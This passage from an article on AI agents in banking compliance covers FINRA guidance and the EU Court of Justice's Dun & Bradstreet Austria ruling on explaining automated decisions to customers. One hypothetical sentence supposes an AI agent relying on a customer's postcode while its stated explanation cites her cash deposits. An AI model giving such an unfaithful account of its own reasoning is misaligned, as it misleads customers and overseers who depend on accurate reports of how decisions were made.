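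FINRA's report is also relevant to explaining why a firm gave its AI a role. It suggests that firms formally approve a generative AI tool before adopting it, test its reliability and accuracy, and document each step thoroughly. A firm that uses such a tool in its supervision may also need to address the model's reliability in its written procedures. The US bank supervisors' model-risk guidance does not cover generative AI agents, so a bank has to set its own standard for approval, testing and documentation.

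### What the bank owes the customer

An examiner may want the full log of a decision, but a customer needs an explanation that lets them spot a mistake and object to it.

The main authority on automated decisions in the EU is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. An Austrian court ruled that the bureau had not adequately explained the assessment. The information the bureau did give her was also misleading, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

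Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the earlier SCHUFA judgment decided when a score counts as an automated decision, but not how much the customer may learn about it. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that customers have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would help most people contest the decision.

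If an AI agent closed the account of a sole trader in Lyon, the bank would have to tell her which facts about her account counted against her, and how. Sending her the agent's log would not satisfy this duty. The word "actually" also makes it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to how the AI decided. If the AI relied on her postcode but cited her cash deposits, the bank would give her a clear but false explanation. She has no right to such an explanation when the AI only closes an alert.

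A vendor may claim that its scoring method is a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the dispute can go to closed proceedings. A bank that buys risk scores should therefore have a contract that entitles it to enough information to explain them.

When a bank suspects a crime, the law limits what it may tell the customer. The GDPR allows EU and national laws to restrict customers' rights to information where this is necessary and proportionate. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will exclude reports of suspicion from its right to an explanation, and US banks must keep such reports secret. The *Dun & Bradstreet* case concerned credit, so it did not settle how a bank should explain an account closure that followed a report.

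The safest course is to write the customer's explanation separately and have someone compare it with the full record before the bank sends it. That person can remove anything that would reveal a report, but should not replace it with an invented reason. The bank should also not give any chatbot that talks to customers access to the case records. Otherwise the shop owner might learn about a report on her by asking why her payment is late.
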